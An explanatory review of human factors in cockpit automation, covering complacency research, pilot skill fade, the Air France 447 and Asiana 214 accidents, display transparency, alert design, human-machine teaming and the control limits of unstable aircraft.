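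The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It similarly concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow an aid's bad advice or miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings in earlier research on partly automated cars. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, but others did not. Some found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. This is only indirect evidence about pilots and drone operators, who have different training and usually more time to respond, but it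 is a reason not to assume that all new automatic systems make their users equally inattentive.

### More automation, worse recovery

If automation causes these problems, more of it might make them worse. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They treated a task as four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over a later stage.

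Onnasch and colleagues could not average the results directly because the experiments measured performance in too many different ways. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to +1 (identical).

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
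|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as subjects rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness here means knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. People did better with more automation until it failed and then did worse, which fits Bainbridge's argument. But the evidence for the harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that more automation made recovery worse. The measure also ignores the size of an effect, so a designer can't use it to estimate how many more failures an operator will mishandle.

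The researchers thought the biggest change came when automation went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure appears to come from only two of the six, because the others did not measure recovery from a breakdown. Still, a plausible explanation is that people who watch a computer choose the actions no longer have to keep thinking about the situation.

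*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion. In one condition, the computer found and identified a target but left the pilot to decide whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in that condition than under full automation.

Most of the subjects in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think these systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Their doubt seems fair for any numerical forecast about an airliner, but it does less to weaken the basic warning that good routine performance is a poor guide to how the operator will cope with a breakdown.

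### The skills that last and the skills that fade

Bainbridge expected manual control to deteriorate without use, but a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had already suggested that some flying skills fade more than others. They trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well if they had learned these skills thoroughly. They had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

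Automation does much of the work for airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether this has an effect similar to that of a four-month break from flying. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flight hours, in a simulator of that aircraft and took away different parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine requests but did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

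The pilots' hand-flying held up well, though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) switched off. On the arrival and the approach, neither switching these aids off nor a lack of recent practice significantly affected how well they held course, speed and altitude. They had more trouble in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. Flying by hand, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 14 of 64 cases. The researchers described the pilots as rusty, which seems accurate.

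Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to follow a route using radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route and shows the aircraft on a map. All of them had learned to use the beacons early in their careers, but none still practised. All but one could still tune the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four missed a descent to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

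Casner and colleagues then gave the pilots three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned them.

| Hidden fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed from course or altitude, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging on the pilot's side | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading wrong on the pilot's side | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
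| Airspeed wrong on every display | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow up. With the first two faults, about a third did not visibly look at the correct instrument elsewhere in the cockpit. With the airspeed fault, 15 of the 16 eventually worked out the problem, but just as many first flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the others set it off four to 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

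The experiment also links fading skill to wandering attention. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot, but about 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots who reported more stray thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they mentally follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't.

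The experiment can't establish that explanation. Some pilots may concentrate less well than others, and so would both daydream more and make more mistakes whatever automation they had used. With only 16 pilots, the measured correlation was 0.56, but the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. No one tested these pilots' navigation before they moved to automated aircraft, so the size of the decline is unknown.

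The good news about hand-flying may not last either. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The 16 pilots had all practised extensively on basic instruments in their initial training. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines and flight schools cut back that training.

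### Practice, rehearsed failures and rotated tasks

The most obvious remedy is to have pilots fly by hand more often. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) gives the idea some support. In the study, 57 Airbus pilots, chosen for their contrasting levels of practice and training, flew a 45-minute simulated approach and landing on basic instruments. Practice and training had a significant effect on how well they flew. But these differences existed before the study, so the better pilots may have differed in other ways too.

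The way pilots usually practise may not preserve the thinking skills that fade. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but they left the flight director on, so a computer still decided where to steer. This exercises their handling of the controls, the skill that lasts best, but leaves out much of the thinking. Casner and colleagues recommend practising navigation and fault diagnosis as well, possibly on ordinary computers, which could make frequent practice affordable. Bainbridge likewise thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a system, although fast, accurate reactions need a realistic one.

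Rehearsing failures has a less encouraging record. In the 747 study, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument indications in their airline training did no better on the three faults than those who didn't. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Such practice also lacks the surprise of a real takeover, when the pilot unexpectedly has to take control from the automation. Instructors can vary the failures and stop announcing them, but they can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point, arguing that the field tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though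 few of its own solutions would succeed without that variation.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer appear to fail more often, because the operator will stop trusting it. An airline or drone company would run this risk if it inserted false failures during normal operations to keep people alert, which the complacency experiments might seem to support. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only gave them more work.

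Deliberately varying the automation's reliability would be worse still. Suppose the automation catches 72% of malfunctions and an alert operator catches 80% of the rest, roughly as in the group with varying reliability. Together they miss 5.6%. If the automation caught 99% and a complacent operator caught only 30% of the rest, they would miss 0.7%, an eighth as many.

Rotating tasks between the person and the computer avoids that problem, because the automation can stay as reliable as before. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people alternate between ten minutes of doing all three simulator tasks by hand and ten minutes with one task automated. Automating one task generally helped with the others, and the subjects showed no lasting loss of performance when they got the task back. But only six people had each task automated, too few to rule out a moderate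 loss, and ten minutes is a short time in which to lose a skill. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency, and reproduces the effect in a computer model. Rotating tasks looks like the most promising remedy for inattention, although nobody should hand a task back to a pilot who is already overloaded.

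None of these remedies makes people good at monitoring for long periods when nothing happens. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring but question whether people can get better at it at all. Practice can still prepare operators for what follows an alarm, but to notice a problem they need something other than willpower, such as an alarm or a task that keeps them involved.

### When more automation is still safer

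Automation can make an aircraft safer overall even if it makes the pilots worse at taking over. Suppose one design has 20 accidents per ten million flights from ordinary human errors. Its automation also fails dangerously ten times, and its pilots, who are in good practice, fail to recover in 20% of those cases, which adds two accidents for a total of 22. A more automated design has only five accidents from ordinary errors. Its automation also fails dangerously ten times, but its pilots are out of practice and fail to recover in half of those cases, which adds five accidents for a total of 10. The second design has fewer than half as many accidents, although its pilots are two and a half times as likely to fail to recover from a dangerous automation failure.

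The advantage disappears if the automation fails often enough. In this invented example, the extra automation prevents 15 accidents per ten million flights but makes each dangerous failure 30 percentage points more likely to end in an accident. The two designs are equally safe at 15/0.3 = 50 dangerous failures per ten million flights, and above that rate the more automated aircraft is less safe. To claim the advantage, a manufacturer needs a good estimate of how often the automation will fail dangerously. It also has to use the 50% failure rate of out-of-practice pilots, not the 20% rate of pilots fresh from training.

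## How displays, alerts and the handover of control help or hinder the operator

Air France Flight 447 was still flyable when its autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost it partly because they misread what the cockpit showed them. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, at night and in cloud, with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust did too. The flight control computers switched to alternate law, a fallback set of rules that no longer kept the aircraft from stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

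According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the engines worked normally and the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs. The correct airspeed returned to the left-hand display after 29 seconds. Until then, the crew could have held a suitable nose angle and thrust, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed advised.

The captain was resting, and the copilot flying from the right-hand seat pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning sounded briefly twice at the start, then continuously from 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The copilot selected full thrust but kept raising the nose. Just under two minutes after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling with its wings at about 40 degrees to the airflow. The BEA thought that only a very determined crew who understood the situation might still have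 recovered the aircraft. The aircraft hit the sea two and a half minutes later, killing everyone on board.

### What the crew saw and heard

The crew noticed almost at once that something was wrong, because a loud alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected. The false airspeeds were much less conspicuous, but both copilots mentioned them within seconds. They had more trouble understanding the problem.

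The central fault display never showed the crew that the airspeed measurements disagreed. Several computers had detected the disagreement, but each reported only how it affected that computer's own functions, such as the loss of the autopilot. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The other copilot read the messages aloud in no clear order. Trying to help, he switched the right-hand airspeed display to another source just as the original was about to recover, so his colleague had a false reading for longer.

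The flight director may have interfered with the copilot's decision about where to steer. Its green steering bars disappeared and reappeared several times on their own. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they reappeared in a mode for climbing at 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thought the copilot probably tried to follow them, but it could not be sure because the flight recorder did not store the bars' position.

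The stall warning competed with a tone that warns of leaving the assigned altitude. That tone had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. One of the pilots pressed an illuminated button, possibly to silence the tone, but the button that would have worked was the unlit one next to it. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning.

Later the stall warning became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack measurements as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice the copilot responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. This flaw is probably the best known, but it can't explain how the aircraft got into the stall. The warning had sounded for 54 seconds before it first cut out, at about the time the captain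 returned, and the BEA thought it was doubtless already too late by then.

### What the BEA found and what others added

The BEA's firmest findings are about what the aircraft did and what the pilots said. It offers several hypotheses about why the copilot kept pulling up, including that he feared flying too fast or believed the aircraft couldn't stall. The causes it lists include startle, poor coordination, a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and the lack of a clear display of the airspeed disagreement.

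Later accounts give the sidesticks a much larger role than the BEA's does. An Airbus sidestick is a small lever beside each pilot, and moving one does not move the other. Critics argue that with the linked control columns of a Boeing, the second copilot would have felt or seen his colleague pulling back. The BEA notes that one pilot can't easily observe the other's inputs, and that darkness and cloud also made the nose angle harder to monitor. But it doesn't list the sidesticks among the causes or propose changing them in any of its 41 recommendations. The critics' explanation is plausible, but it is an inference.

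Other crews had met the same fault in the same family of aircraft. Almost all who heard the stall warning thought it was irrelevant, and in the cruise incidents the BEA studied, no crew used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. So the confusion on Flight 447 was not limited to two weak pilots. But those other crews stayed close to their flight path, so the interface made an accident more likely but not inevitable.

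### Mode confusion on Asiana 214

Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about what the automation is doing or will do next, which can arise when the automation behaves differently in different modes. Mode confusion contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains that the aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. But that mode flies the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected, which was above the aircraft's current altitude, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally controls speed by adjusting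 engine thrust, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. NTSB's *Operational Factors* records that the pilot flying had not called out his selection of flight level change. The pilot monitoring him was setting the flaps at about that moment. At 500 feet the airspeed was the correct 137 knots, but it was falling fast because the engines were still idling. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but they did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

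The logic behind HOLD was hard to guess. The autothrottle could "wake up" and add thrust if the aircraft became too slow, even when a pilot had switched it off, but not when it was in HOLD. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator quoted in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, said this protection would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident. The pilot told investigators he was "astonished" at how far the speed had fallen, according to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots.

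Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the airspeed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB included the crew's mistakes in the probable cause. It listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. That seems fair, because a pilot has to watch the airspeed on an approach whatever the autothrottle is doing, but a designer should expect some pilots to rely on a protection that works in nearly every other mode.

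The NTSB asked the FAA to require better 777 training on autothrottle modes. It also wanted a low-energy alert that accounts for the phase of flight, as ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* reported. The alert looks like the stronger remedy, because it would help a pilot who had forgotten the training.

### Showing what, why and what next

The label HOLD gave the Asiana crew only the name of a mode. A useful display would also have shown that nothing was controlling the airspeed, that this had happened because the pilot moved the levers to idle, and that the speed would soon be too low to fly safely. Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

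Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Thirty people planned missions for several uncrewed vehicles with a computer that recommended two plans per mission. Its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. At the next they also saw the reasons for it, and at the highest they also saw its likely outcome and the uncertainty. Participants became better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones as transparency increased. They took no longer over each decision, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload.

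More information does not always help the operator. Wright and colleagues, in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), had people guide a simulated military convoy with a route planner that was right 66% of the time. Those who saw the planner's reasons did better and were less inclined to follow bad advice than those who saw only its suggestions. A third group received still more detail and did worse than the group that saw the reasons without it. The extra detail may have been hard to interpret, which would have made accepting a suggestion easier than evaluating it.

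Explanations can also persuade people of things that are false. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had volunteers judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. The volunteers were not pilots and faced no danger, but a rushed pilot has even less time to look for the flaw in a convincing explanation.

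It also matters whether a display describes the situation or shows the operator what to do. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots dealt with simulated icing. Some had a display showing where the ice was, some had one showing what to do, and others had no aid. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. The researchers preferred the descriptive display unless the system was perfectly reliable. A flight director's bars show pilots what to do, so this finding is a good reason to remove them when the data behind them are in doubt. The BEA recommended that the bars disappear, or show a suitable command, whenever the stall warning sounds. It also asked regulators to consider an angle-of-attack indicator, since the A330's pilots had no direct reading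 of that angle, which determines whether the wing stalls.

### Trust that matches reliability

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time can't tell whether to trust it in a particular case. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time in the two-thirds of cases that are clear, and 50% of the time in the rest. A pilot who always follows it will be right 80% of the time. If the aid shows which cases are doubtful, and the pilot alone would get 70% of those right, a pilot who follows it only in the clear cases will be right about 87% of the time, even though the aid is no more accurate.

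In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had thirty flight instructors each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a running estimate of its confidence. Pilots with the running estimate stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is better evidence for cockpits than most transparency experiments, because the participants were pilots and the study measured whether they kept the aircraft flying. The benefit depends on the confidence estimate being accurate, and an aid facing a fault that nobody foresaw may show high confidence when it is wrong.

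### Ranking alerts

Trust also affects how operators respond to alarms. In alternate law at high altitude, moderate turbulence can briefly set off the A330's stall warning when the aircraft is in no danger. If 49 out of 50 such warnings are harmless, a pilot who ignores them all will be right 49 times but may die the other time. Duration could distinguish real warnings from harmless ones, since turbulence causes short, cut-off warnings, while the third warning on Flight 447 lasted most of a minute before it first stopped. But two brief warnings had come before it, and the BEA thought they may have led the crew to doubt it.

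Designers usually rank alerts by how soon the pilot has to act, so an impending stall should take precedence over a deviation from the assigned altitude. They can enforce this by silencing the altitude alert. The BEA also wanted a visual stall indication alongside the voice warning, because people under a heavy workload can fail to hear an unusual alarm. On Flight 447, the red-and-black strip that normally marks the stall speed had disappeared along with the airspeed data, so the voice was the only unambiguous warning left.

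However, when one fault triggers many alerts, as the false sensor reading did on the 737 MAX, ranking them by urgency doesn't help the crew find the cause. The BEA recommended studying a dedicated message for cases in which the computers have identified the common cause. On Flight 447, a message reading "airspeed unreliable" would have pointed to the right procedure. Such a message works only for causes the designers anticipated. For other faults, designers may be able to offer only a display that groups related symptoms, and a wrong grouping could send the crew to the wrong checklist.

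### Sudden and gradual handovers

The pilots of Flight 447 had to take over when the situation was most confusing. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected almost together, and the aircraft began to respond differently to the controls. In roll, the sidestick now moved the control surfaces directly, and the copilot's large corrections kept the aircraft rocking from side to side. In pitch, the computers would still have kept the aircraft nearly level if the copilot had not moved the sidestick forward or back. Roll and pitch therefore needed different handling, but the copilot was also pulling back while busy with the roll.

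Handing over control in stages would separate some of these changes. The automation might announce that the airspeeds disagree, hold the nose angle and thrust until the pilot confirms being ready, and then pass control. That would give the crew a chance to get a feel for the situation, as the plant operators Bainbridge described did for their process by arriving early.

Automation that has lost its data may not be able to fly the aircraft safely during a gradual handover to the pilot. In December 2010 the European regulator told A330 crews not to reconnect the autopilot after such a loss until the airspeeds had been consistent for 30 seconds, because it could pitch the aircraft up or down violently. A gradual handover therefore suits faults that leave the automation with enough good information to hold the aircraft steady. With other faults, a sudden handover is sometimes less dangerous,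 provided the aircraft handles in a way the pilot is used to.

Designers also have to decide how automation returns after disconnecting. On the A330, the autopilot and automatic thrust returned only when a pilot pressed a button, but the flight director's bars returned on their own. The BEA thought a pilot could take the bars' return as a sign that they were valid again. It recommended reviewing whether the crew should have to re-engage them, which would also prompt the crew to check the mode.

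### The feel of the controls

Linked controls let each pilot feel what the other is doing. Some newer aircraft with electronic controls also have this feature. The sidesticks of Gulfstream's G500 business jet, for example, move together without a mechanical linkage. On Flight 447, linked sticks might have stopped the two copilots from working against each other. At one point the left-hand pilot took over the controls and his colleague took them back almost immediately, without either of them saying so. Later both were moving their sticks at once.

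The sidestick also lacked the growing resistance that warns a pilot when a conventional aircraft is slowing down and needs a harder and harder pull to keep the nose up. In the form of alternate law that Flight 447 was in, the computers kept the nose up, so with too little thrust the aircraft would eventually stall without anybody touching the stick. The horizontal stabiliser also moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The BEA thought the missing feel could have contributed to the copilot not recognising the approaching stall.

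Asiana 214 shows that physical feedback can also go unnoticed. The 777 has linked control columns, and its thrust levers move when the autothrottle changes the thrust. The levers were at idle within reach of both pilots, but neither reacted until it was too late. Physical feedback is useful when a pilot's eyes and ears are busy, but a pilot who expects the computer to move a lever can easily miss that it hasn't moved.

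### Letting the pilot and the machine question each other

Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which teaches them to share information, confirm that the other pilot has understood, and challenge decisions that look wrong. This broke down on Flight 447. The second copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but he gave no target altitude or nose angle, and his colleague never explained what he was trying to do.

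In *Why Human-Autonomy Teaming?* (2017), Shively and colleagues at NASA proposed that operators and automation should communicate in both directions, that the automation should explain its reasoning, and that the operator should direct it through "plays", which are plans agreed in advance. Their example was a tool that recommends airports for a diversion. It showed how it had weighed factors such as weather and distance, and the operator could change the weights and ask for a new recommendation. Operators in NASA's simulations generally preferred the version with these features, but the experiments on persuasive explanations suggest that preference is weaker evidence of the features' value than better decisions would be.

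*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) went further and checked such a partnership mathematically. The team, which included engineers at the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, built a software copilot for an air taxi. In one scenario, tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable. The copilot compares the satellite sensor with two other position sensors and treats each as reliable if it roughly agrees with at least one of the others. It reports the faulty sensor and waits for the pilot to agree or disagree. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the copilot proposes another landing site and gives its reasons.

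The researchers wrote formal rules for the pilot and the copilot. One rule required the pilot to answer every message about an unreliable sensor, and another required the copilot to keep the current sensor unless the pilot agreed that it was faulty and another was available. They then used a program to prove that if both follow their rules, the team as a whole has certain properties. For instance, if the pilot disagrees with the copilot about a sensor, the sensor in use does not change. The researchers also translated the copilot's software into a form that a second program could check, and ran 50 queries on it across the two scenarios.

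The checking and simulation together uncovered nine errors before anybody flew with the software. Five were in the copilot's design. In two places, for example, the copilot ignored the pilot's answer, and in another it could recommend switching to a sensor without checking that the new one was reliable. Two errors came from the translation, one from the copilot's written requirements and one from the pilot's. Mistakes like these would undermine two-way communication.

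The proof holds only if the pilot answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work, although these are the ways a human safeguard most often fails. Their rules also allow a pilot to keep a faulty sensor in use by wrongly rejecting the copilot's warning. If two sensors are wrong in the same way, the copilot will reject the good one. Formal checking is valuable for ensuring that the machine does its part, but the assumption that the pilot will answer needs testing with people.

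### Finding bad divisions of work early

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) presents a method for examining what happens when the human or the machine does not do its part. It is meant for the design stage, when changes are cheap. An analyst draws the human and the machine each as a loop of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting, then marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks how the exchange could fail. For instance, the machine's output might be inaccurate, biased or unstable, and the person might ignore it or use it for something the designers didn't intend. The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

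A hypothetical air traffic control tool recommends a landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. If small changes in the data keep changing the recommendation, the controller may not have time to understand it. Some controllers will then stop looking at it, while others will accept it without understanding it. One remedy is to make the tool change its recommendation only when the data have changed by a meaningful amount.

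Asking the same questions about the A330 might well have identified the flight director bars that disappeared and reappeared, or the stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse, though this is easy to say after the accident. Larwood and colleagues have not tested the method on operators or compared it with older methods, and its usefulness is limited by the analyst's imagination.

Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer who studies how crews and automation share work, criticises how designers make an earlier decision, which tasks to give to each. In *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014), she and Karen Feigh argued that giving each side the tasks it does best is not enough. Each side must also be able to do all of its tasks together, and the coordination this creates must be manageable. A pilot who can monitor the airspeed, set the flaps and talk to the controller separately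 may be unable to do all three at once.

On this view the roles are interdependent, so the designer has to plan the work that connects them as carefully as the tasks themselves. Trouble is likely when the automation has authority over something for which a person remains responsible, because the person then has to monitor the automation as well. Airspeed on Asiana 214 is an example. The pilots were responsible for it throughout, but they had left it to the autothrottle, which was designed so that it could stop controlling airspeed without requiring a pilot to take over. Requiring a pilot to acknowledge the change would have closed that gap, but it would also have added an interruption to a busy approach.

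### When the time is too short

Better interfaces mainly shorten the time a pilot needs to notice and understand a fault. They have much less effect on how long the pilot takes to move the controls, and none on how long the vehicle takes to respond. Suppose a crew takes 10 seconds to notice a fault, 20 to understand it, 5 to decide and 5 to act, and the aircraft needs another 15 to recover. A very good display might cut the first three steps from 35 seconds to 5, reducing the total from 55 seconds to 25. That would be fast enough if the aircraft had 40 seconds left, but still too slow if it had only 10.

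An earlier alert can sometimes give the crew more time to act. The Asiana crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too slow, and an alert some seconds sooner could have left them enough height to climb away. But an earlier alert is possible only if the danger develops gradually enough for a sensor to detect it in advance. Changing the wording or colour of a display could not have helped in the JetBlue dive of 2025, which lasted four or five seconds.

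## Why some unstable aircraft cannot be flown by hand

Without their computers, a few aircraft would diverge from steady flight so fast that even an alert pilot with a clear display could not control them by hand. They are usually unstable in pitch because their lift acts ahead of their centre of gravity, a condition engineers call static instability.

Pilots can fly some statically unstable aircraft by hand, including the Wright brothers' aeroplane (Stein, 2003). They also tolerate some slow divergences, such as the spiral mode, in which an aircraft left to itself rolls into a tighter and tighter turn. In *Design Challenges Faced by Actively Stabilized High-Performance Aircraft*, Takahashi (2025) regards this mode as satisfactory if it isn't too fast. A pilot can easily correct a deviation that takes 15 seconds to double in size, but not one that doubles in a tenth of a second.

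### Why designers accept the instability

Besides allowing a smaller tail, instability can make an aircraft more manoeuvrable and quicker to respond to commands. Supersonic aircraft have another reason to be unstable at low speed. The point where the lift acts moves sharply backwards as the aircraft passes the speed of sound, so an aircraft that was already stable at low speed would then need a large downward force on its tail, which causes drag. To avoid this, the designers of NASA's X-29 made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds and accepted that it would be far more unstable at lower speeds. Its unstable pole *p*, the rate at which it diverged, reached 6 radians per second in some conditions.

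The expected reduction in drag doesn't always appear. According to NASA's fact sheet *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021), the X-29 did not show the overall reduction that earlier studies had suggested.

High-speed aircraft tend to be slender, with heavy components along the fuselage, and Takahashi explains that limits on the size of the tail can prevent some of them from having enough natural stability to keep the nose pointing into the wind. A computer then has to supply the missing stability by moving the control surfaces. A surface typically moves about 30 degrees each way, but Takahashi considers a quarter of the available control power a reasonable share for automatic stabilisation, because the aircraft needs the rest for steering and for staying balanced in steady flight. The computer can therefore use up its share well before the surface reaches its stop.

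### A stick one foot long

Stein compares flying an unstable aircraft to balancing a stick upright on one hand. Suppose the stick has length *L* and all its weight is at the top. When it tilts slightly, gravity accelerates the tilt at a rate of *g*/*L* times the tilt itself, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The tilt then grows exponentially at the rate

*p* = √(*g*/*L*)

A short stick topples faster than a long one, which is why a broom is easier to balance than a pencil. For a stick one foot (30 cm) long, *p* is about 6 radians per second, the same as for the X-29 at its most unstable, so the time to double is 0.69/6, or about 0.12 seconds. Stein did not expect a pilot to manage this without automatic help, "at least for very long".

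Balancing a stick is comparable to flying an unstable aircraft because the equations for the two are very similar. In both, one part of a disturbance dies away while another grows at about the same rate. A fast enough machine can balance a one-foot stick, so whether a vehicle can be controlled depends on how fast it diverges compared with how fast the controller can correct it.

### What a controller cannot get rid of

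A controller's available bandwidth, Ω, is the highest frequency at which it can reliably correct the vehicle. Stein put a person's bandwidth at about 10 to 15 radians per second, or roughly two cycles of correction per second. Reaction time, lags in the nerves and muscles, and the weight of the limbs all limit it. Stein mentioned years of experiments on military pilots but did not detail them, so the range is approximate.

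Sensitivity measures the controller's error at each frequency. If a pilot wants the nose to rise and fall smoothly by one degree, the sensitivity is the size of the error in degrees. At a sensitivity of 0.1, the nose stays within a tenth of a degree of where it should be. Above 1, the error is larger than the movement the pilot wanted.

The American engineer Hendrik Bode found that no controller can keep the sensitivity low at every frequency. The natural logarithm of the sensitivity is negative when the sensitivity is below 1 and positive when it is above 1. For a stable vehicle, the logarithms over all frequencies add up to zero, so an improvement at some frequencies causes an equal deterioration at others. For a vehicle with one unstable pole, they add up to π*p*:

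∫ ln|*S*(ω)| dω = π*p*, over all frequencies ω from zero upwards

Here *S*(ω) is the sensitivity at frequency ω. A better controller can't reduce this total. Stein called it "dirt" and compared a control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but can't get rid of it. The total is larger for an unstable aircraft than for a stable one.

The available bandwidth determines how much room there is for the dirt. Above Ω the controller has little effect and the sensitivity is close to 1, so nearly all of the total has to fit between zero and Ω. The average logarithm in that range is therefore about π*p*/Ω. The peak can't be lower than the average, so, approximately,

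peak sensitivity ≥ e^(π*p*/Ω)

The table compares a person with a bandwidth of 12 radians per second with a computer that has 40.

| Unstable pole *p* (rad/s) | Equivalent stick | Time to double | Lowest possible peak, person | Lowest possible peak, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 ft | 0.69 s | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 ft | 0.35 s | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 ft | 0.23 s | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 ft | 0.12 s | 4.8 | 1.6 |

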